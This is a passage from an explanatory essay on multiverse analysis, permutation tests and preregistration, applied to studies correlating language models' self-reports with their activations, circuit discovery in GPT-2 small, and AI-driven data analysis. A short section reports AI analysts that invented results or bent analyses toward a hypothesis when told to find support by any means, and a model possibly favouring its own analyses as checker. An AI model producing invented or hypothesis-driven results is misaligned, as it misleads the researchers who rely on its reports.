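Dadfar reported several versions of most correlations, which together make a very small multiverse. The last column applies only to spectral power, which Dadfar divided by the number of tokens.

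| Model, words and summary | Pearson, all runs | Pearson, outliers removed | Rank correlation | Pearson, power per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, loop and autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 | |
| Llama, surge and maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 | |
| The same, steered runs | 0.41 | Not reported | Not reported | |
| The same, change within pairs | 0.40 | Not reported | Not reported | |
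| Llama, shimmer and norm variability, steered runs | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.31 | |
| The same, change within pairs | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.39 | |
| Llama, pulse and low-frequency power | 0.29 | Not reported | Not significant | About 0.28 |
| Qwen, mirror and low-frequency power | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, expand and low-frequency power | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, resonance and maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.31 | |
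| Qwen, resonance and mid-frequency power | 0.45 | Not reported | Not reported | −0.04 |

The table has 25 correlations besides "pulse" and the last row, which Dadfar did not count as findings. All 25 are positive and significant.

Sorted by size, the results for "mirror" form a nearly flat curve from 0.54 to 0.62, and those for "loop" rise gently from 0.36 to 0.44. The results for "expand" jump from 0.38 to 0.58 because the treatment of extreme runs matters most for that pair. The same is true for "resonance" and the maximum norm.

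For the five unsteered pairs among Dadfar's findings, the Pearson correlation from all runs is the highest in its row or within 0.01 of the highest. Selection could explain this, because if Dadfar noticed these pairs for their high Pearson correlations, other statistics would tend to give lower values for the same pairs. A few extreme runs could also have raised Pearson's r in each case.

The agreement between the variants is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three variants use the same runs, words and layer. For "loop", they are only three of the 2,520 specifications. They vary the correlation coefficient and the exclusion rule, one at a time, and keep the other five choices fixed. None of them adjusts for length.

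### The joint test

Counting the significant specifications is not enough to judge a multiverse, because a correlation that arises by chance under one specification will usually appear under similar ones too. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values as a first summary. This average is the expected p-value of a study that picked its specification at random. But it does not show how often a set of results this strong would occur if the self-reports and activations were unrelated.

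Simonsohn and colleagues answer that question by shuffling the data. For "loop", the test would work as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation under every specification. Record the median correlation and the share of correlations that are positive and significant.
2. Shuffle the word counts among the 50 runs. Keep the counts for all four word lists together, and keep each run's activation summaries together.
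3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and record the same two numbers.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value for the median is the share of shuffles with a median at least as high as the real one. The p-value for the share of significant results works the same way.

Like the permutation test on the largest correlation in a layer sweep, this test accounts for the overlap between specifications, but it evaluates all the results together instead of only the largest correlation. With 5,000 shuffles, the design would need about 12.6 million correlations, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly.

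Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 shuffles for the hurricane data. They also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names, some of them distinctively Black.

| Claim | Significant in the predicted direction | p, median effect | p, share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 37 of 1,728 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
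| Applicants with Black names get fewer calls from employers | 85 of 90 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Applicants with Black names benefit less from a better CV | 13 of 90 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Although 99% of the hurricane estimates had the predicted sign, the p-value for that share was 0.16, because overlapping specifications often have the same sign by chance. In the last row, only one of the two joint statistics is significant, so researchers should choose which one to use in advance.

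The joint test also helps with word counts. Ordinary p-values for Pearson's r can be wrong when a few runs contain most of the words, but the same error occurs in the shuffled data, so the comparison remains fair. Simonsohn and colleagues showed this with simulated data that violated the regressions' assumptions. Each regression alone gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while a joint test based on resampling kept the rate at about 5%.

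### Why plain shuffling breaks the link with length

Shuffling is valid if, under the null hypothesis, any run could equally well have had any other run's word count. This is plausible when an experimenter assigns names to CVs at random, but not for loop words, because longer runs tend to contain more of them. Shuffling can give a 3,000-token run the count from a 30,000-token run, which removes the relation between word count and length as well as any relation between word count and activations.

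In the earlier example, loop words and autocorrelation each correlate 0.6 with length, which alone gives them a correlation of 0.36. After plain shuffling, the correlations average zero, so 0.36 looks surprising. If most specifications do not adjust for length, the joint test will probably be significant for the same reason.

For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. The R-universe software first fits each specification and forces its effect to be zero. In specifications that don't adjust for length, the effect includes length's contribution, so a correlation caused by length still counts as a departure from the null hypothesis.

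A better solution is to shuffle only among runs of similar length. The researcher sorts the 50 runs by token count, divides them into bands, and shuffles the word counts within each band, so long runs receive counts only from other long runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this works when the confounder has a few distinct values. Under the null hypothesis, the words and the activations are independent among runs with the same value, so shuffling within that group is valid.

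Runs in the same band still differ slightly in length, so the test doesn't fully account for length's effect. The table shows how much of the effect remains in the example above, if the lengths follow a normal distribution. The closer the average after shuffling is to 0.36, the better the test accounts for length.

| Bands | Runs in each band | Average correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain shuffling) | 50 | 0 |
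| 2 | 25 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.35 |

With ten bands, an observed correlation of 0.36 is no longer surprising. Even a band of five runs can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are more than enough different shuffles.

Bands with fixed boundaries, such as 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, might put most runs in one band and very few in another. Bands with equal numbers of runs avoid this. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) derives limits on the false-positive rate of tests with such bands. It also finds that, when the confounder has a linear effect, small bands of a fixed size can perform as well as bands that grow with the sample.

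Banding also makes it easier to adjust a partial correlation for length. Plain shuffling takes the words from one text and the activations from another, so each artificial run has two lengths, and it is unclear which to adjust for. Within a narrow band, the two lengths are nearly equal, so the choice matters little.

The hurricane test has a similar weakness. All storms before 1979 had names of a single gender, so shuffling names across the whole period breaks the link between a storm's name and its year. Shuffling separately before and after 1979 would have preserved that link. The test found no effect, so this weakness did not produce a false positive.

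Shuffling within length bands does not account for repetition, another possible cause of the "loop" correlation. Researchers could define bands by both length and repetition, but with five levels of length and four of repetition, 50 runs would average only 2.5 per band. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) notes that choosing bands becomes very difficult when there are many confounders.

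### Finding which specifications hold

A significant joint test means that at least one specification probably reflects a real relation, but it does not identify which ones do. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) describes an alternative called PIMA that identifies them. It corrects each specification's p-value for all the others and puts a lower limit on how many specifications have a real effect. A researcher can then choose a specification after seeing the results and still keep the chance of any false positive at 5%.

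PIMA assumes the observations are independent. That suits Dadfar's 50 runs but not Martorell and Bianchi's ratings, because ten ratings come from each conversation. Vesely and Andreella's extension, PIMAX, handles such data by reducing each conversation to one number, such as the slope relating its ratings to its probe scores. It then randomly flips the signs of the conversations' contributions to see how large an effect would arise by chance. Analysts therefore don't have to specify exactly how the ratings within a conversation depend on each other. In an ordinary mixed model, that choice can produce false positives.

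Both methods test whether an effect is zero in each specification as written. A specification for "loop" that doesn't adjust for length could therefore pass because of length alone.

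## What multiverse studies of language models have found

No one appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a correlation between a model's self-reports and its activations. Dadfar reported some alternative analyses, as did Martorell and Bianchi, but far fewer than a multiverse would contain. The nearest evidence comes from studies that varied one part of the process, such as the analysis of a model's internal workings, the prompts in an experiment, or the analyst.

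### Circuits in GPT-2 small

Mahale studied circuit discovery, which searches a network for a small set of connections that produces a particular behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019 with 32,491 connections in this analysis. It had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, here "Anna".

To find out whether a connection matters, researchers replace the signal it carries, for example with the signal from an altered sentence, and measure or estimate how much the output changes. Mahale took every option from published software:

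- six ways of scoring connections (a seventh crashed every time)
- seven ways of replacing the signal
- four kinds of altered sentence
- four metrics for judging a circuit, and three thresholds for how well it must do
- two prompt formats and five random seeds

Two of the seven replacement methods do not use altered sentences, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of method and sentence. The full grid has 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561.

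A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The claim stated whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and how large it was. If n_c of the N specifications give claim c, the chance that two specifications disagree is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This came to 73.2%. The most common claim was of a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a small one in the late layers (28.5%). Regardless of circuit size, 47.9% of specifications pointed to early layers and 43.6% to late ones.

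The circuits might have been different descriptions of the same mechanism, so Mahale also compared their answers. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but circuits with the same accuracy would match almost as often by chance.

The 73.2% disagreement rate does not apply to self-report correlations, because Mahale's program could produce nine different claims, while a correlation is often judged only as significant or not. With two possible verdicts, two specifications can disagree at most about half the time. Mahale's closest equivalent is a simpler claim with two possible versions, on which specifications disagreed 39.5% of the time.

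### Fixing one choice at a time

Mahale also calculated how often two specifications disagreed if they had one choice in common.

| Choice held fixed | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered sentences | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, but fixing two together might reduce it much more than fixing one. Replacement method and altered sentences together explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size strongly affects the claim. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.5%.

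The random seed determined which sentences the analysis used. Fixing it barely changed the 73% disagreement, so no seed made one claim systematically more likely. The claims could still have varied from seed to seed, because disagreement would also stay at 73% if each change of seed changed the claims at random. Comparing specifications that differ only in their seed would test this more directly.

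If seeds matter little, a larger sample of sentences would not have resolved the disagreement. For "loop" and autocorrelation, too, more runs would narrow each specification's confidence interval but might not bring the estimates closer together. But Mahale studied one small model on one task and had not yet run a planned second model.

### Anchoring in 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro varied the experiment itself in a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The study tested nine models from three families for this effect, using three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two treatments of outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

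The usual anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect, and 0.4 if estimates differ by 40 between people shown the number 100 and people shown 200. Human results are typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's results ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. They could also have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

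The range exaggerates the problem, because the highest and lowest of so many results would be far apart even if the results differed only by noise. If the true index were 0.4 in every specification and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the results would still run from about −0.3 to 1.1.

Some of the spread may reflect real differences, such as one model showing anchoring and another not. Only the treatment of outliers is a choice about analysis, and the other choices define 1,215 different experiments. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

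All 2,520 specifications in the multiverse for "loop" reanalyse runs of one model under one prompt, so they cannot show whether the correlation depends on the prompt's wording. Testing that would require perhaps 50 new runs for each wording.

### Many analysts with the same data

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a precisely defined quantity to estimate, and let each model choose the analysis. The hypotheses related skin tone to red cards in football, AI assistance to programmers' speed, and television news to the consistency of Americans' political views. Four models from the Claude and Qwen families produced 4,946 analyses. Another AI system checked them for faults such as invented results, and 3,303 passed.

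For television news, the analyses that passed the check included both positive and negative estimates. Some models were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and others were told to find the strongest support for it by any means. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The check removed 57% of the analyses from the group with the most extreme instructions, compared with 21% to 23% from the groups not told to search for support, but it did not eliminate the difference in support between the groups.

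Instructions can also change the conclusion without changing the estimates much. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a coding agent was told to choose the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A second agent's verdicts changed much less. A specification curve would not show this change in verdict because it shows only the estimates. The two versions of Dadfar's paper are a human example, since they make claims of different strength from the same headline correlations.

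The AI analysts agreed much more closely when Bertran and colleagues gave them one human team's published method for the football data, and their new estimates clustered around that team's own. Researchers could test Dadfar's paper in the same way, by giving AI analysts the data from the 50 runs and the published description of the method. The paper does not define an outlier or specify whether the autocorrelation covers the whole run, so the analysts would have to make those choices themselves. The spread of their results would show how much the choices affect the estimates.

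A multiverse can also support the original finding. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had used a language model to classify sentences by German politicians. The study had found that politicians from left-leaning parties used more warm and cooperative language. Linde and colleagues ran 960 specifications using other language models and older classification methods. Most estimates had the same sign as the original, although their size depended on the classifier. The result was least certain in samples with equal numbers of sentences from each party, where most confidence intervals included zero.

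### Options that are not equally good

A wide spread of results may reflect poor analysis options rather than a fragile finding. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, showed this with simulated data on 300 people, in whom inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of variables to adjust for and four rules for outliers. Across all 1,216 specifications, the median effect was 0.01 and only 27% of the results were significant. They then kept only the options they could justify from the quality of the measures and the assumed causes. The six remaining specifications were all significant, with effects of 0.14 to 0.16.

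Most of the error came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Adjusting for a shared effect distorts the relation between its causes. When Del Giudice and Gangestad adjusted for fatigue in the same six specifications, the effects dropped to between −0.04 and 0.01.

Text length could play the same role in Dadfar's data. Suppose loop words and autocorrelation are unrelated, but each makes a run longer and has a correlation of 0.6 with length. Adjusting for length would then create a partial correlation of (0 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or −0.56. If length instead increases both, the adjustment is correct. The correlations can't distinguish these cases, but an experiment could. Researchers could randomly assign runs to 200, 500 or 1,000 observations and see whether the number of loop words and the autocorrelation change with the length.

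Del Giudice and Gangestad had a personal reason to care about bad analysis options, because other researchers had used a multiverse in 2019 to dispute their work on whether women's preferences for muscular men change over the menstrual cycle. Del Giudice and Gangestad replied that only two of the five body measures in that multiverse independently predicted how physically dominant the men looked. Their simulation is still convincing, but they knew the true causes because they had created the data. Researchers working with real data can disagree about which six specifications to keep.

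The same objection applies in part to Mahale's study. Researchers use the options found in published software, but those options may not suit the question being studied. Two of the metrics also measure different things, since sufficiency is how well a circuit works alone and comprehensiveness is how much the model loses without it. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different questions. But pairs of specifications with the same metric still disagreed 59.4% of the time, so the choice of metric cannot explain all of the disagreement.

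### Who writes the list

Choosing which options to include in a multiverse analysis is also a researcher degree of freedom. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute over how teenagers' use of digital technology relates to their well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues ran their own on the same datasets, focusing on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Two multiverse analyses can disagree, as two single analyses can, but readers can at least see which options the teams chose differently.

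Even careful researchers may struggle to decide which alternatives to include in a multiverse analysis. Linde and colleagues were unsure whether to treat their classifiers as interchangeable, because the original study had chosen its language model for scoring best on a test set, which would be a reason to exclude the others. They included the others anyway, partly because a classifier with a better score can still make errors that bias the later analysis.

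Other people or AI systems could write the list of specifications instead of the researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents proposed about 6,000 specifications for one question, of which 4,392 passed an automated review. Using agents makes it harder for researchers to leave out specifications that might undermine their result, but the researchers still choose the agents and write their instructions.

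Adding options can also raise or lower the summary figure. Mahale's software lacked at least one defensible replacement method. Mahale's 73.2% disagreement is an average over pairs, so including the missing method would lower it if that method mostly produced the most common claim. The omission therefore does not support Mahale's conclusion that 73.2% is a lower bound on the disagreement across all the field's defensible choices.

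### A comparison that reversed

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the random ones disagreed more often (42.3%) than the discovered ones (27.5%). Including comparisons between circuits of different sizes made the random ones look more consistent, with disagreement rates of 67.7% for random circuits and 73.2% for discovered ones.

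| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered | Disagreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34% to 58% | 64% to 73% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with at least 1,000 connections touch every component of the network, so they always produce the same claim, which lowered the overall figure for random circuits. The comparison at equal sizes is fairer, but more than half of its pairs are circuits with only ten connections. The table supports the narrower conclusion that discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections. For much larger circuits, this random baseline is uninformative.

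A self-report multiverse could have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher compares the median correlation in introspective texts with the median in descriptive texts, but some specifications fail in the descriptive texts because a rare word never appears. The two medians would then cover different specifications, which alone could explain the difference between them. The researcher could prevent this by comparing only the specifications that work in both kinds of text.

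### P-values across specifications

Mahale did not calculate a p-value across specifications, because these form a designed grid, not an independent sample. Simonsohn and colleagues do calculate such a p-value, using their joint permutation test. This is consistent with Mahale's reasoning, because the test shuffles the data and doesn't treat the specifications as independent.

Treating the specifications as independent would be a serious mistake, because those that overlap often agree by chance. If 1,400 of the 2,520 correlations for "loop" were positive, treating the correlations as independent coin tosses would give a p-value below one in ten million.

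Rohrer and colleagues question whether the null hypothesis for a whole curve makes sense and matches the conclusions readers draw. A joint p-value is easier to interpret if each curve covers only one question. Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, originally saw it mainly as a way to criticise published studies.

Readers can also misread percentages of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues cite a warning about the "illusion of probability", where readers assume that the most common result is the one most likely to be true. Mahale's most common claim came from 41.1% of specifications, but that is not the probability that the claim is right. The percentage depends partly on which specifications yielded a claim. The comprehensiveness metric supplied a quarter of the original grid but 52% of the specifications that yielded a claim, because the other three metrics failed the threshold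 far more often.

### Biases that every specification shares

A multiverse cannot reveal an error that affects all its specifications equally. Every specification for "loop" uses runs in which Llama wrote a long numbered list. If that format alone produced a correlation of about 0.3, the specification curve could be nearly flat and the joint test significant, even though self-examination contributed nothing to the correlation.

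Agreement between AI analysts has the same weakness. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as one of the four analysts and to check all the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own analyses and 26% to 48% of those by each of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have produced the best analyses, or it may have been more likely to accept methods it would have chosen itself. Having a different model or human statisticians check a sample of the same analyses would help distinguish these explanations.

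## What preregistration can and cannot fix

Preregistration records when researchers made their choices, whereas a multiverse analysis shows only how much the result depends on those choices. Researchers write down their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they collect data, then post the document on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. They can keep the document private until they publish. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains that researchers may still change the plan if the final report describes each change and gives the reason.

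A preregistration would have shown when the word lists in Dadfar's study were drawn up and why the family of tests contained nine. If a dated plan had listed those nine tests, sceptics would have had no reason to correct for 30 or 108. The plan would also have fixed whether to judge the results by Pearson's r or the rank correlation, a choice on which the result for "loop" depends heavily.

Dadfar describes the study as a "standard exploratory-to-confirmatory pipeline", in which runs of closed models suggested the hypotheses and runs of Llama and Qwen tested them. Without a dated plan, readers have to take that description on trust. Dadfar also calls the descriptive controls "built-in replications", but they only test whether a correlation is absent from other texts, whereas a replication would test whether it recurs in new introspective runs.

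### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have used preregistration long enough to measure its effects, and the results are mixed. Some of the studies they examined were registered reports, a stricter form in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. It also summarised three earlier comparisons, by Scheel and colleagues, Toth and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz (*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, 2019).

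| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary | 69% | 68% |

Registered reports had by far the largest gap. An ordinary preregistration does not stop a researcher from abandoning a study with a null result, or a journal from rejecting it, whereas a journal commits to publishing a registered report whatever the results. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to include all of them.

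The evidence on effect sizes also conflicts. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Their comparison studies came from across psychology, so the gap might partly reflect which fields preregister most. van den Akker and colleagues matched each preregistered study with one from the same year that cited similar papers. The average effect size was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in effect size or in how often they reported null results. Vaccaro nonetheless cites their study as evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results.

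Preregistered studies had larger samples than studies that weren't preregistered, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and more of them justified their sample size with a power calculation (55% compared with 23%). Preregistration may not be the cause, since researchers who preregister may be more careful. Still, a preregistration form that includes a power calculation would be useful in a field where 50 runs is a typical sample.

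Many researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Of 38 plans, 11 were too hard to find or too vague to compare with the paper. Among the other 27 studies, two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every change, and 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it. The undisclosed changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Claesen and colleagues counted small discrepancies as well as large ones, so these figures do not show how many conclusions would have changed if researchers had followed their plans.

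*Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. In a study of 300 preregistrations, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that mismatches mainly involved data collection, statistical models and exclusions. A registration therefore protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper.

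### A template for experiments on AI

Vaccaro's template adapts preregistration to experiments with AI agents. Researchers using it specify the exact model version, because "GPT-4" can refer to several. They identify a downloadable model by its compression method and its hash (a short code calculated from the model's files, which changes if the files do), and a hosted model by its version name and access date. They also record the exact text of every prompt and list settings such as temperature, random seeds and maximum response length.

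Researchers also use the template to report how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the one that gave the expected result. Researchers then name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and say how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. They can also register a decision in stages. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers would add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot was below 20%.

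Studies that correlate self-reports with activations need seven further entries.

| Entry | What a vague entry leaves open |
|---|---|
| Word list | Whether "loop words" include "cycle" or "looping" |
| Counting rule | Whether a line that the model repeats 50 times counts once or 50 times |
| Layer | Whether numbering starts at the embeddings or the first layer, which can make "layer 5" two different layers |
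| Token position | Whether the activations include the prompt, or come from before or after a rating question |
| Activation summary | Whether "autocorrelation" covers the whole run or short windows |
| Text length | Whether to divide by length, calculate a partial correlation or do neither |
| Control comparison | Whether the researcher will test the difference between the two correlations or only note which one is significant |

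The safest way to remove ambiguity from a preregistered analysis is to register the analysis script, after checking that it works on data from earlier runs. A study that uses a probe should also register the texts used to build the probe and a test the probe has to pass. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, checked their probes by regenerating the responses at 100 turns per model, with the model instructed to express each end of the scale.

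### A model registration for "loop"

The following registration would test Dadfar's main finding in new runs. It keeps the original model, words and activation summary, but adjusts for length and gives the control texts the same format as the introspective ones.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Introspective runs with more loop words have higher autocorrelation at a given length, and this relation is stronger than in runs about roller coasters |
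| Model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the file hash; 4-bit; temperature 0.7; at most 32,000 new tokens |
| Prompts | Dadfar's neutral prompt, word for word, and a version asking for 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster (both attached) |
| Runs | 200 per prompt, alternating; seeds from a public lottery draw after registration; no analysis until all 400 are complete |
| Word count | Total of "loop", "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical", including plurals; each repeated line counts once |
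| Activations | Output of the fifth layer at every generated token, excluding the prompt |
| Summary | Correlation between the norms of successive tokens over the whole run |
| Exclusions | Runs with more than 10,000 characters of repeated lines; no other outliers |
| Analysis | Partial rank correlation between word count and autocorrelation, controlling for the number of tokens |
| Decision | Supported only if the introspective correlation is positive with p < 0.05, and the 95% bootstrap interval for its difference from the roller-coaster correlation is entirely above zero |
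| Earlier work | Dadfar's 50 runs, the failed replication, and a list of all pilot runs |

If the true correlations are 0.3 in the introspective runs and zero in the others, this study has roughly an 85% chance of meeting both conditions. It needs no correction for multiple tests, because the hypothesis must pass both tests, and the probability of passing both by luck cannot exceed the probability of passing either one alone. A negative result would also be informative, because with 200 runs the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero extends only about 0.14 on either side.

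Each commitment is open to dispute. For example, someone who agrees with Dadfar that length is part of introspection would object to the partial correlation, but could register the unadjusted correlation as a separate hypothesis. Both sides would then know in advance what each result would mean.

### Registering a whole grid

Researchers who can't justify a single specification can register a multiverse of them. For example, the registered plan for Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2 small listed 18,480 specifications, the program for turning a circuit into a claim, and the threshold for each conclusion, such as counting claims as unstable only if they disagreed in more than 20% of pairs. Mahale also drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each direction the results might take, which made it harder to present either outcome as a surprise.

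A log recorded every departure from the plan, with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. Entries could be added but not changed. When one of the seven methods for scoring connections crashed every time, Mahale reported the failure and dropped its 2,640 specifications instead of repairing the software. Mahale also left out some unusable confidence intervals instead of looking for a better formula, because choosing a formula in response to a result was the practice under study.

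One measure that Mahale registered, the gap between how often the claims disagreed and how often the circuits' answers did, was misleading. The gap was well above the registered threshold overall, but below it at six of the ten circuit sizes. The paper reports both results and explains that the overall figure would mislead on its own. Without the registration, a researcher could have reported only the figure that better suited their argument.

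Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, so registration need not delay research much. The time stamp is the weak point because the plan is a tagged version in a public code repository, and the usual software for such repositories lets users choose a version's date and move its tag. A copy on an independent registry would be better evidence of when the plan was fixed. Mahale has also registered a smaller grid for a second model, with criteria for replication and refutation.

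A researcher could combine the two methods for "loop" by registering the single test above as the main analysis and the 2,520 specifications as a second analysis. The second analysis would use one joint statistic and shuffling within length bands. The main test would give a clear result, and the second analysis would show whether that result depended on the registered choices.

### What a registration leaves open

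Preregistration controls errors that come from choosing an analysis after seeing the data, but it doesn't fix an analysis that was wrong from the start. A raw word count is still confounded by text length even if researchers register it. In the earlier example, length alone produced a correlation of 0.36, and a registered study with 200 runs would typically give a p-value below one in a million.

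A registered measure can also capture the wrong thing. Suppose a team had wanted to learn how the model was doing during the conversation, and had registered Martorell and Bianchi's probes at the tokens after the rating question. The team would probably have confirmed its hypothesis, even though the question itself shifts the probed state. Similarly, registering the autocorrelation of norms would not make it a measure of looping.

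Because runs cost little, a researcher can also generate them privately until a correlation appears and then register it as a prediction. If they test it on new runs, a correlation that arose by chance will usually disappear, and the piloting does no harm. But if they present the pilot runs as new data, the time stamp doesn't show that the prediction came before the data. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, which makes cheating riskier but can't prevent it.

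Registrations should often fix the random seeds in advance, but doing so makes it easier to cheat by running the study before registering it. With the same software and hardware, a seed usually gives the same text each time, so a researcher could run seeds 1 to 200, see the result and then register exactly those seeds. Taking the seeds from a lottery draw held after registration prevents this, because nobody could have known the seeds beforehand. Other people can also regenerate some of the texts to check that the runs are real, although small differences between machines may change the texts.

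A registration cannot show that a researcher ran no other studies in private. If each study has a 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who privately registers and runs 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one, and can publish only that study. Making registrations public from the start would expose the other 13. If they stay private, readers have to rely on the researcher's honesty.

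According to Vaccaro, companies may change a hosted model's behaviour without changing its name, so even a perfectly preregistered experiment may not be repeatable a few months later. Saving every prompt and response preserves the evidence but doesn't let anyone rerun the experiment. This affects activation studies less because they mostly use downloadable models. But Dadfar's vocabulary came partly from 145 runs of three closed models, and nobody will be able to repeat that step once the companies withdraw them.

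### The debate in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues think that researchers who study language with computers should preregister their studies. In 2021 they found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned the practice. They argue that writing down expectations separates tests of a hypothesis from exploration and makes unexpected findings easier to recognise. They also acknowledge the objection that a field with little theory may need better theories before it can run meaningful tests, which applies strongly to self-reports. For example, preregistering layer 5 would not explain why the word "loop" should track activations there.

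Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) are more sceptical in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, which is written as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One worry is that researchers will explore the data first and register only what looks promising. Another is that people who have publicly predicted a result will defend it more stubbornly. Preregistration might also steer students towards safe hypotheses, or let one team claim an idea and discourage others from testing it.

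They also argue that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One setting where a technique helps is enough to show that it can help, but showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. Similarly, refuting the claim that some introspective words track some activation summary would require testing every pair of words and summary. A preregistration can replace that claim with one about a single pair in one model, and a single negative result can count heavily against the narrower claim.

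Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers would have to approve each registration, so some of their objections apply less to a short, time-stamped form. They propose requiring preregistration only for studies that test a hypothesis in an area where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as medical or legal decisions. Elsewhere, they expect open data and quick replication to correct errors with little effort. The "loop" result partly supports them, since a failed replication appeared within about a month.

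Their rule would work well for studies of self-reports. A first search for words that track activations, such as Dadfar's, could remain exploratory if the paper said so. A study that a company would use to decide whether a model is distressed, or whether to trust its account of its own plans, should be registered, because a false positive could do harm.

Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result. Researchers already preregister meta-analyses for the same reason, since reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing.

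### Whether openness could do the same work

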